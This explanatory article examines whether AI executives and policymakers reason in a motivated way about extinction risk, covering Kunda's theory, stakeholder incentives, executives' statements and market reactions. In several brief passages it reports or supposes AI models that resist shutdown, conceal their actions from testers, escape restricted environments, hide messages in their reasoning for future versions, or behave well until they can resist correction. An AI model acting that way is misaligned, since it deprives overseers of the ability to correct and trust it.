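# Motivated reasoning about extinction risk from AI among developers and policymakers

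## What motivated reasoning is, and who has a stake in the debate

Motivated reasoning means forming or keeping a belief partly because one wants it to be true, while feeling objective. In the debate over whether artificial intelligence could end humanity, people on several sides accuse their opponents of it. The accusation matters most for the executives who build advanced AI and the officials who could regulate them, because their money, power and reputations depend on how dangerous the public believes the technology is. Some critics say executives understate the danger to avoid regulation, while others say they exaggerate it to impress investors or shut out competitors. A third camp thinks the executives mean what they say.

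ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, sorts the feared catastrophes into two groups. In one, an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability and takes control of people. In the other, a rogue state or criminal group uses AI as a weapon, for instance to create and spread a lethal disease. As early as 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control. According to the report, no one knows how likely any of this is.

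A person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts his between 10 and 25 per cent. Business Today gives 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and more than 10 per cent within a decade for Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown. These figures are hard to compare because some have a deadline and others do not, and because some speakers mean extinction while others mean existential risk, the broader risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future.

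The best-known public commitment on the subject is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, who ran the three most prominent frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models). Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman, also signed. Meta's leaders did not, as the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted.

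The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such fears and to show how many experts shared them. They have their own stake in the debate, since the Center is a non-profit whose mission is to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The sentence commits signatories to very little. It contains no probability, date or proposed law, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could honestly sign it. Signing was also weak evidence of belief, because someone who did not share the concern could sign with little to lose. Shelving a profitable model would be stronger evidence. The statement did establish that the heads of the leading companies would say in public that their industry's product might kill everyone, while continuing to build it.

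### One claim, four explanations

If the chief executive of a frontier developer tells a legislature that the risk of extinction from AI is very small, her statement has at least four possible explanations.

She may have judged honestly. She has read the best arguments for alarm, put them to her researchers, and concluded that engineers will find and fix dangerous behaviour before systems become powerful enough for it to be fatal. Serious people hold this view. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of the education company Coursera, compares AI to aviation in NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), saying that nobody controls aeroplanes perfectly but decades of finding and fixing faults have made them quite safe. The executive still has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias her judgement, whether or not it has.

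Or she may be engaged in motivated reasoning. Her fortune and her life's work depend on the risk being small, so she wants it to be. When her staff report that a model tried to avoid being shut down in a test, she asks what was wrong with the test, but she asks nothing when a model passes. Each of her questions is sensible taken alone. She believes the answer she gave to the legislature.

In strategic misstatement, a speaker says in public what she does not believe because it benefits her. Unlike someone engaged in motivated reasoning, she has not deceived herself. For example, an AI executive might tell her board that she puts the extinction risk at 15 per cent. A month later, wanting to avoid a licensing law that would delay her next product, she tells legislators that the risk is tiny.

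Finally, she may not know the subject. She came up through sales and knows the argument mainly from films. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists ignorance of the literature as a cause of scepticism separate from conflict of interest, and adds that some people have met only weak versions of the argument and reasonably reject those. But his discussion of conflict of interest does not distinguish strategic misstatement from motivated reasoning. He cites both oil companies that denied climate change "despite knowing better", which is strategic misstatement, and Upton Sinclair's remark about the man whose salary depends on not understanding something, which describes motivated reasoning.

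These explanations can combine. An executive may leave the literature unread because she suspects she would not enjoy it, or repeat a convenient line until she believes it. Distinguishing them still matters because the remedies differ. Reading can help with ignorance and a subpoena may expose a lie, but neither does much for a person who has read everything and sincerely weighs it in a biased way. Motivated reasoning is hardest to distinguish from honest judgment, because the same behaviour fits both a biased reasoner and an honest one with different prior beliefs. This is the identification problem. Even a correct diagnosis would not settle how large the risk is, because an executive's bias makes her word weaker evidence but the risk may still be small.

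All of this applies equally to an executive who says that the risk is large.

### Kunda's account

Psychologists who study motivated reasoning mostly work from a review article by Ziva Kunda, then at Princeton. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

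Accuracy goals generally make people think harder. They pay closer attention to the information, use more complex rules, and show less of several common biases. This doesn't always improve their reasoning, since someone who trusts a faulty method may apply it more diligently.

Directional goals affect beliefs less directly than the phrase "wishful thinking" suggests. On Kunda's account, people who want a conclusion feel obliged to justify it in a way that would persuade a dispassionate observer. So they search memory for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new theories. A student who wants to believe that she will do well remembers past successes more readily than failures, and may work out why her personality suits academic life. Her search is biased, but she sees only the evidence it turned up, all of which may be true. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of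 objectivity" for the result. She also suggests that the wish may affect only which question people ask. They ask whether the thing they hope for is true, then look for confirming instances, as people ordinarily do. An executive who asks whether the company's model is safe will recall different evidence from one who asks whether it is dangerous.

Kunda writes that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and strong arguments often force them to accept unwelcome conclusions. This offers less protection when the evidence constrains the answer only loosely, as it does for extinction from AI. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so there is no accident record to consult, and informed estimates of the risk run from LeCun's near-dismissal to the roughly 80 per cent of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Scott Alexander cites in Astral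 Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. People can find respectable reasons for almost any number in that range, so their wishes can strongly influence which one they choose. This includes people who would like their warnings to prove right.

Kunda was answering an objection that recurs throughout the AI debate. Critics in the 1970s had argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motivation, because people's existing beliefs made self-serving conclusions look more plausible to them. Kunda replied that a single motivational process could account for findings that the critics had to explain with a new assumption each time, and that no purely cognitive explanation fitted the experiments on bodily arousal. She conceded that the evidence for her proposed mechanism, the biased memory search, was "by no means ironclad". Even if her reply succeeds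 for people in general, it does not show that any particular executive's reasoning is motivated. People who already expected AI to be manageable before they had a stake in it may have found it easier to take a job building it.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that researchers now usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where directional goals are strong and outweigh accuracy goals. They prefer to treat the two kinds of goal as separate forces, so an executive can badly want the truth and also badly want it to be reassuring. They leave open whether money can trigger motivated reasoning by itself, or whether money and other specific goals matter only through a person's identity. They think identity is more likely to be the key variable, but call for further tests. If identity is the trigger, looking only at financial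 interests would miss people such as a campaigner who owns no shares but whose standing rests on having warned early.

Writers on AI have applied the idea mainly to developers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Kunda on the human tendency to ignore whatever would keep us from seeing ourselves as doing good, and lists this tendency with profit and national security among the pressures behind risky development. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a more precise version. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, so a developer who writes one about its own system has a directional goal from the start. The developer might, for example, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. This argument is more persuasive than most because it doesn't assume that engineers are greedy or dishonest.

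People on both sides of the debate accuse the other of motivated reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers argue about AI risk, records six who attributed complacency to denial, self-censorship or motivated thinking, and one who attributed talk of existential risk to male status anxiety.

### Who gains from which estimate

A conflict of interest can be described without deciding whether it has biased anyone, because it is only a stake. The table lists what each group could gain if the public came to think the risk was high, or low. The arguments behind it repeatedly refer to regulatory capture and racing. Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the regulated firms, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. Racing is developing AI as fast as possible for fear that a rival company or state will get there first.

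| Group | Possible gains from a high public estimate | Possible gains from a low public estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Publicity; investors who read danger as power; safety as a selling point; rules that hurt smaller rivals | Fewer rules and delays; less public backlash |
| Chipmakers | Customers who believe the technology is powerful and buy early | No slowdown in orders or data-centre construction |
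| Large technology firms | Rules that only rich companies can afford; a brake on AI start-ups that compete with them | Continued sales of computing to those same start-ups; freedom to sell their own models |
| Open-model companies, which publish models for anyone to download | Little, unless the public comes to fear concentrated control of AI most | Freedom to keep publishing |
| Investors | Higher valuations, if danger suggests capability | Faster growth; no sudden fall in share prices |
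| Safety organisations | Donations, recruits and access to officials | Some credit for having reduced the danger |
| Critics of present harms | General alarm that may also produce laws on existing systems | Attention for discrimination, copyright and jobs |
| Elected politicians | Support from worried voters; authority over a powerful industry | Investment, growth and a lead over rival states |
| Security agencies | A mandate to inspect models; larger budgets | Fast military adoption with few restrictions |

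Anthropic's own stakes are unusually well documented because it published the prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026. In it, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. The founders present the company as existing in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers, which makes those dangers part of its case to investors. But Anthropic also warns that a serious accident at any developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes its warning that failure to manage safety risks could damage the brand.

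Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of language. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Ng says that such claims help to convince investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus to sound like a normal company. Much of the text may be there because companies that sell shares must disclose what could go wrong, so a long list of risks is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes.

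Critics were dismissing warnings about AI as salesmanship years before the prospectus. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) notes that Elon Musk faced this accusation, and responds that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before it first appeared. The gift suggests early concern, but it does not show that his later warnings had no commercial use.

Investors' interests are similarly split. If Ng is right, talk of extinction raises valuations, but Business Today reported that many investors sold shares and prices fell after the September 2026 calls for a slowdown. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that shareholders will punish a company that looks slow and too safe compared with its rivals. The sums are large, with Anthropic's expected value above $1 trillion according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists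 93 pages of risks*.

Part of that money goes to suppliers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI for computing that runs on Nvidia's chips. A slowdown would put such spending in doubt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that no slowdown will happen. Amazon's interests are mixed, because the big cloud providers also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. If Anthropic slowed down, Amazon would lose growth from a customer but also face less competition.

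Companies that publish their models openly have the most to lose from a high estimate of extinction risk. Ng alleges regulatory capture, saying firms that spent billions on training want governments to block free alternatives. LeCun likewise calls "capture and centralized control" of AI the biggest danger. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander points out, so he also has a stake in the dispute.

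Safety organisations lean about as heavily towards a high estimate, since a charity devoted to preventing catastrophe would lose much of its purpose if donors thought the danger negligible. Critics who focus on AI's present harms compete with them for attention. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender objects that journalists treat industry insiders as the experts, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and label critical voices as sceptics. She may well be right about the coverage, and she would also gain if it changed.

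Politicians face worried voters and an industry that promises growth. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* describes a hearing on the danger that the New York City Council held in October 2026 while it considered bills on disclosure and outside approval of AI systems. President Trump has called the fears a "hoax", and his stated reason for pressing on is the racing argument that "whoever wins AI wins".

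Security agencies want AI monitored, but they also want to use it. TVW reports that, under a voluntary arrangement, American intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, which makes sense only if the models might be dangerous. Yet according to Nolan, the Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

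Stakes like these predict behaviour poorly. Open-model companies and chipmakers gain mostly from a low estimate of the risk, so a warning from one of them would be surprising and therefore informative. A frontier developer gains from stressing the risk to investors and playing it down to regulators, so its incentives can explain, after the fact, whatever its chief executive says.

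## The case that industry leaders understate the risk

A company that develops AI quickly keeps most of the profit, but if the AI causes a catastrophe, nearly all of the harm falls on people who own no part of the company. Economists call such harm an externality. Pollution is the usual example, since a factory that can dump waste in a river for free will dump too much. Critics of the AI industry argue that its leaders face the same temptation on a far larger scale, and that it leads them to understate the danger.

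A hypothetical example shows how far a company's interest can diverge from everyone else's. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model a year early. Extinction would wipe out the shareholders' investment, so in purely financial terms the early release benefits them if it adds less than 5 per cent to the chance of extinction. Suppose also that humanity as a whole, shareholders included, would gain $1 trillion from having the model early, and that each of eight billion lives is valued at a modest $1 million. The possible loss is then $8,000 trillion, so the release is worthwhile for humanity only if it adds less than one in 8,000 to the chance of extinction. If the added risk is between one in 8,000 and one in 20, the release is profitable for shareholders, but its expected harm to humanity exceeds the benefit. Lawsuits can't correct this difference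 in incentives, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and no court would exist after extinction to order the payment.

The executives would die too, unlike a factory owner who lives upstream of his own pollution, and this should make them more careful. But an executive who weighs only her own life and her family's still leaves out almost everyone else. She may also believe that rivals would build the same system a few months later if she stopped, so stopping would cost her company a fortune and barely reduce the danger.

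### From taking risks to understating them

A chief executive with a reason to take too much risk also has a reason to understate it, because other people can stop her. If she puts the chance of extinction at one in ten, legislators have grounds to demand a licence or a halt. If one of her products later causes a smaller disaster, the victims' lawyers can quote her to show that she knew it was dangerous. Yampolskiy thinks developers reasonably fear that a first concession could lead to expensive safety requirements, a moratorium like the one on human cloning, or an outright ban.

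A company can understate a risk without anyone lying. Suppose a researcher finds a model concealing its actions in three tests out of a hundred. Her manager has to fit twenty findings on one page, so he writes that the behaviour is rare and the team is working on it. The lawyers advise the chief executive not to speculate about remote harms, and the press office prepares her to talk about medicine and jobs. When a journalist asks about extinction, the chief executive answers that nothing she has seen in current models alarms her. Her answer is true, but the public has heard less than the researcher knew.

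Hiring and resignations can have the same effect. A board is unlikely to choose a chief executive who thinks the product might kill everyone, and frightened employees may leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Such departures make a company's staff more optimistic on average even if nobody changes their mind. But some worried employees stay. Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, according to NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...': Satya Nadella Joins AI Slowdown Debate*.

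Motivated reasoning can lead an executive to understate the risk if she looks for flaws only in the alarming reports. Her private estimate then matches her public one, but both are lower than they would be if she had no money at stake. Nobody can observe what she would have thought without that stake, so motivated reasoning is much harder to prove than lying.

### What the executives have said

Industry leaders have often publicly offered reassurance about the risk from AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected many examples in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete, in December 2024.

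Nvidia makes most of the processors that train large AI models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the most dismissive of the group. In November 2023 he told a *New Yorker* writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. The comparison is poor because developers often can't predict what AI will do, as engineers can with a microwave. In September 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described an incident in which OpenAI's models had altered their own written reasoning to leave messages for future versions of themselves. "We don't know why," he said, according to Financial Express. Huang did express some concern in 2023, saying that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop.

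In a January 2026 podcast reported by Windows Central, Jensen Huang called the intentions of those spreading gloom "deeply conflicted" because, he said, they were chief executives advocating for their own companies. He also complained that pessimism was scaring people away from investing in AI, including in work that would make it safer, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). In March he was milder, saying that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). Around the start of May he acknowledged that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help, but said that their predictions would backfire, as Ma (2026) reported in Fortune. According to index.vn, he also called a 20 per cent estimate of existential risk "ridiculous".

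Huang's tone hardened in September, after Coxon's resignation. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Five days later he said that companies should pause if they find a product unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can". Then, in an interview that CBS News published as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he made his best-known remark, that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, and said that scaring people was irresponsible.

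Huang was responding to warnings about the end of the decade, and someone could consistently put extinction by 2030 at one in a million and extinction this century at one in ten. But there is reason to think he meant more than that. *There's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030* (King, 2026) describes him as saying that AI poses no extinction risk at all, and his reported scorn for the 20 per cent figure was not limited to 2030. Even for 2030, a careful forecaster would not say exactly zero, though people often say "zero chance" for emphasis.

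Huang also questioned his opponents' motives. Asianet Newsable's *AI extinction fears 'unfounded,' a 'hoax': Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* quotes him saying in the same interview that people spreading these fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", perhaps politics or a wish for attention. He suggested that companies calling for a slowdown actually want relief from existing laws that make them liable for harm. The same conflict-of-interest argument applies at least as well to him, since Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Lovely.

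Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has become more precise about AI risk over the years. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was saying only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. On 15 September 2026 he argued against an industry-wide slowdown. His reason was that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", so developers already have an incentive to align their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

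Zuckerberg is replying directly to the externality argument, claiming that companies do pay for unsafe AI because they lose customers. He added that they face legal liability for harm and that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. He also endorsed independent evaluators. His argument works well for an agent that books the wrong flight or leaks a customer's files, because the customer notices and can leave or sue. It works badly when a model does what its user asks and the user is making a weapon, or when a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction. In those cases customers have no reason to leave until it is too late.

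Microsoft's leaders have changed their public position on AI risk the most. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals humans at all kinds of tasks. Four months earlier, he had told an interviewer that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened and that the answer was to make sure it never did. On 13 September 2026 he welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, and said that superintelligence was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reports that he made this statement a day after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development.

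Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped", and in December 2023 that powerful AI tools were more likely to save people than destroy them. The current chief executive, Andy Jassy, has mostly talked about opportunity. His April 2024 letter to shareholders praised the coming benefits and did not mention extinction. In 2026 he wrote that AI may have an impact comparable to electricity and seems to be arriving ten times faster, as TechRadar's *'AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity'* reports, so he can't be relying on the view that AI is too weak to matter. That September he said at Harvard Business School that Amazon's AI business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year. In Harvard Gazette's *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO* (2026), he comes across as more hopeful than alarmed about jobs. Amazon's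 statement on the wider dispute, covered on 18 September by Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), called for strong safeguards but did not back a slowdown, and a spokesperson said that Amazon saw no need to choose between progress and safety.

### Lovely's argument

Lovely disputes the view of many critics that technology companies promote talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. If such talk were profitable, he argues, the richest technology companies would do the most of it, since they employ excellent marketers and have profited enormously from AI. But in 2024 he found only one current head of a giant technology company, Musk, who said explicitly that AI was an existential risk. The others mostly promised great benefits and manageable risks, as one would expect if alarm were bad for business.

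He thinks fear of regulation is probably the strongest pressure on them, and cites the fact that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He adds that Altman and Amodei themselves began to sound more optimistic as their companies grew. But he allows that executives may have changed their minds as they watched AI develop.

The argument is good against the idea that extinction talk serves the whole industry, but weaker against the idea that it serves a few companies, because companies differ in what they sell. Alarm could help a developer that markets itself as careful while hurting a chipmaker that needs everyone to keep buying. One reader of the essay pointed to an academic paper on open AI models, which found that organisations tied to Microsoft had lobbied on both sides. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, wanted open-source AI left unregulated, while Microsoft's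 partner OpenAI argued that the most capable models should not be open, so Microsoft could gain either way.

Amazon is a partial answer to this objection. It sells Anthropic a vast amount of computing, so if warnings brought Anthropic more customers, Amazon would profit too. Yet its leaders have not joined in the warnings. This suggests they expect alarm to hurt Amazon's business more than it helps. Their silence is weak evidence about whether they are privately alarmed, because leaders who thought AI was perfectly safe would be just as quiet about extinction.

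### Tobacco and oil

Yampolskiy uses historical examples to argue that a motive for silence can lead to actual understatement. Tobacco companies told the public for years that cigarettes were safe and not addictive, and oil companies rejected concern about fossil fuels and the climate. He concludes that people in an industry can't be counted on to support rules that would hurt them personally. AI developers have careers, reputations and stock options that depend on development continuing unobstructed, and he thinks any ethics panel would flag this conflict of interest. He also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum for a motive unrelated to money. A machine that outperforms humans threatens people's sense of their own worth, so some may reject the evidence that it is coming.

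The comparison is accurate about incentives, because in each industry the people best placed to study the danger also stood to lose most by confirming it. Respectable people ran those companies too, which is why critics are not very reassured by an executive's sincerity or good character.

The comparison with tobacco and oil companies is weak because those companies had measurements of harm that their products were already causing. Researchers could count cancers among smokers, and they could later compare Exxon's internal climate projections with its public statements. No AI company has a comparable measurement of extinction risk. Yampolskiy himself says that superintelligent systems don't yet exist and so can't be tested for safety. He therefore calls doubt about them scepticism and reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing AI. An executive who calls extinction unlikely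 may be wrong, but she is not contradicting a result from her own scientists.

A narrower version of the analogy still holds. AI companies do measure how their current models behave, including how often they deceive testers or break out of restricted environments. A company that hid those results while telling the public that its models were under control would be acting much like the tobacco companies. Disclosing such results is evidence against the comparison, and OpenAI did disclose the incidents that alarmed Suleyman.

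History also can't show that a particular denial is false, because a company with a harmless product has just as much reason to call it harmless. In their 2023 survey of AI risk scepticism, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean similarly write that they cannot "in good faith" judge whether any given sceptic has an ulterior motive.

### They may believe it

The simplest defense of the executives is that they mean what they say. Bezos and Zuckerberg were dismissing the danger years before ChatGPT, when much less AI revenue was at stake. Huang has said roughly the same thing since at least 2023, even as other technology leaders grew more worried. People who find the case for extinction risk unconvincing are also more likely to end up running companies like these, so the executives' optimism may have come before their stake in AI. None of this rules out motivated reasoning, which produces sincere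 beliefs, but it counts against the idea that they are all secretly terrified.

Industry leaders' public reassurances are weak evidence of what they believe. Suppose an executive who thinks the risk is negligible would publicly dismiss it 95 per cent of the time, while one who secretly fears it would do so 80 per cent of the time. A listener who initially considers the two equally likely and then hears a dismissal should be only about 54 per cent confident that the executive is sincere.

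Some people at these companies have also spoken against their apparent interest. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. So did Bill Gates, its co-founder, though he had held no formal role there since 2020. In September 2026 Suleyman defended the new warnings as responsible and not self-interested, and said that "regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word". A cynic could object that signing was easy and that Microsoft might benefit if the leading developers slowed down, especially since Nadella was insisting when Suleyman spoke that a handful of companies must not control superintelligence. But Scott signed within weeks of Nadella telling WIRED that he wasn't worried. They were senior executives of the same company with much the same commercial interest in AI, so that interest can't explain why they took such different positions.

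## The case that industry leaders exaggerate the risk

Amodei and Altman warn the public about AI, while Huang and Zuckerberg reassure it. Critics allege that leaders who give such warnings exaggerate the danger to impress investors with their product's power, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, win rules that shut out rivals, or escape existing liability laws. These motives don't all fit together, because a company that talks about extinction to distract legislators wants less regulation, while one that hopes to shut out rivals needs more.

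A motive isn't enough to show that a leader exaggerates the risk. A critic needs evidence that she privately believes the risk is lower than she says, or an independent argument that it is low. The political scientist Ian Bremmer takes the second approach in GZERO Media. He finds accounts of how AI would destroy the world vague, and expects AI to cause crises that kill people without ending civilisation. He concludes that AI leaders exaggerate, "in some cases subconsciously and in others strategically". The first is motivated reasoning and the second is strategic misstatement, but Bremmer doesn't say which leaders are doing which. Someone who found the case for extinction risk stronger could look at the same companies and see no exaggeration.

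### Danger as advertising

"Doomsaying is great marketing," the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark after the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement. If AI could end humanity, it must be very powerful, and a business that hears this will worry less about extinction than about falling behind competitors who use AI. Governments may likewise decide that they can't let China develop it first. Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most were genuinely concerned, so he was alleging mixed motives.

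Bremmer applies the argument to the share listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were planning in 2026. Both companies were spending huge sums, much of it borrowed, and needed to excite investors. He adds that a slowdown would be convenient for companies struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times from September 2026, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, who similarly thinks the companies want investors to see them as the safest bet in the industry.

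The usual objection to the claim that AI companies exaggerate the risk to attract customers is that telling people a product may kill everyone is a poor way to sell it. This objection is stronger against the idea that warnings attract customers by themselves than against the idea that they do so when the company also promises to be careful. A hospital choosing software to handle patients' records would not normally favour a supplier whose chief executive talks about human extinction. But the warnings mostly concern future systems, so the hospital's managers might decide that today's version is harmless, that the company must be technically ahead, and that people who worry this much will be careful with the records.

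Share prices offer a rough test. Amodei called for slower development on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk agreed with him over the weekend. Shares in many AI companies fell when markets opened on Monday. The table combines figures from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

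| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| PHLX index of chipmakers | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| SpaceX, Musk's company, which has an AI business | −2% |
| S&P 500 index of large American companies | −0.5% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday (software) | +4% to +7.4% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta (cybersecurity) | +12% to +14% |

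The companies that supply and finance AI lost value, which they should not have done if warnings simply made AI look valuable. The gains went to cybersecurity companies and to software makers that investors had expected AI to undercut. But some large AI developers also gained. By late that morning Alphabet, which owns Google, was up almost 2 per cent and Microsoft 1.6 per cent, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. On his account, they would gain from a slowdown whether or not anyone thought AI dangerous.

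The market reaction is weak evidence about the companies that critics accuse most often. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so nobody could observe what the warnings did to their value. SoftBank is the closest substitute for OpenAI, but Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably not list until the following year, which delayed SoftBank's chance to cash in. Oil prices and government borrowing costs were rising on the same day, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Investors also heard the warning together with the call for a slowdown, and without that call they might have welcomed the warning as a sign of how powerful AI was.

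Some analysts expected the call to change little. Luria doubted a real slowdown was under way, because the companies had not announced a halt to training. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought that even a pause in development would not reduce growth by much, because existing models could still serve customers. Chip shares seem to have recovered some ground over the next month, since 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026) describes a fall on 15 October as erasing nearly a month of gains.

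### Drawing attention from present harms

Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about hypothetical catastrophes to make discrimination, deepfakes and false information seem minor, and to appear to be the only people able to control their machines. He contrasts this with the strategy of the tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Most industries have since copied the tobacco companies, he writes, but the AI companies' strategy is new.

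Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, a few months after the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its words and moments later praised voluntary rules the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. He doubts that executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was working.

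However, ChatGPT appeared between the earlier documents and von der Leyen's speech, and it could have alarmed her without any help from executives. Kayser-Bril also remarks that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophes, always played them down. He takes this as a sign of how cunning AI companies are, but it is at least as consistent with Lovely's argument that alarm is bad for business. If Lovely is right, executives who spread alarm have some reason other than profit.

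Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that exist now, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Calo wrote that fixing biased or wasteful systems takes staff and money, while a company can respond to the risk of extinction with workshops, vague papers and a few donations.

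Exaggerating the risk of extinction would distract the public only if hearing about it made people care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether it does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Later versions also asked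 how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

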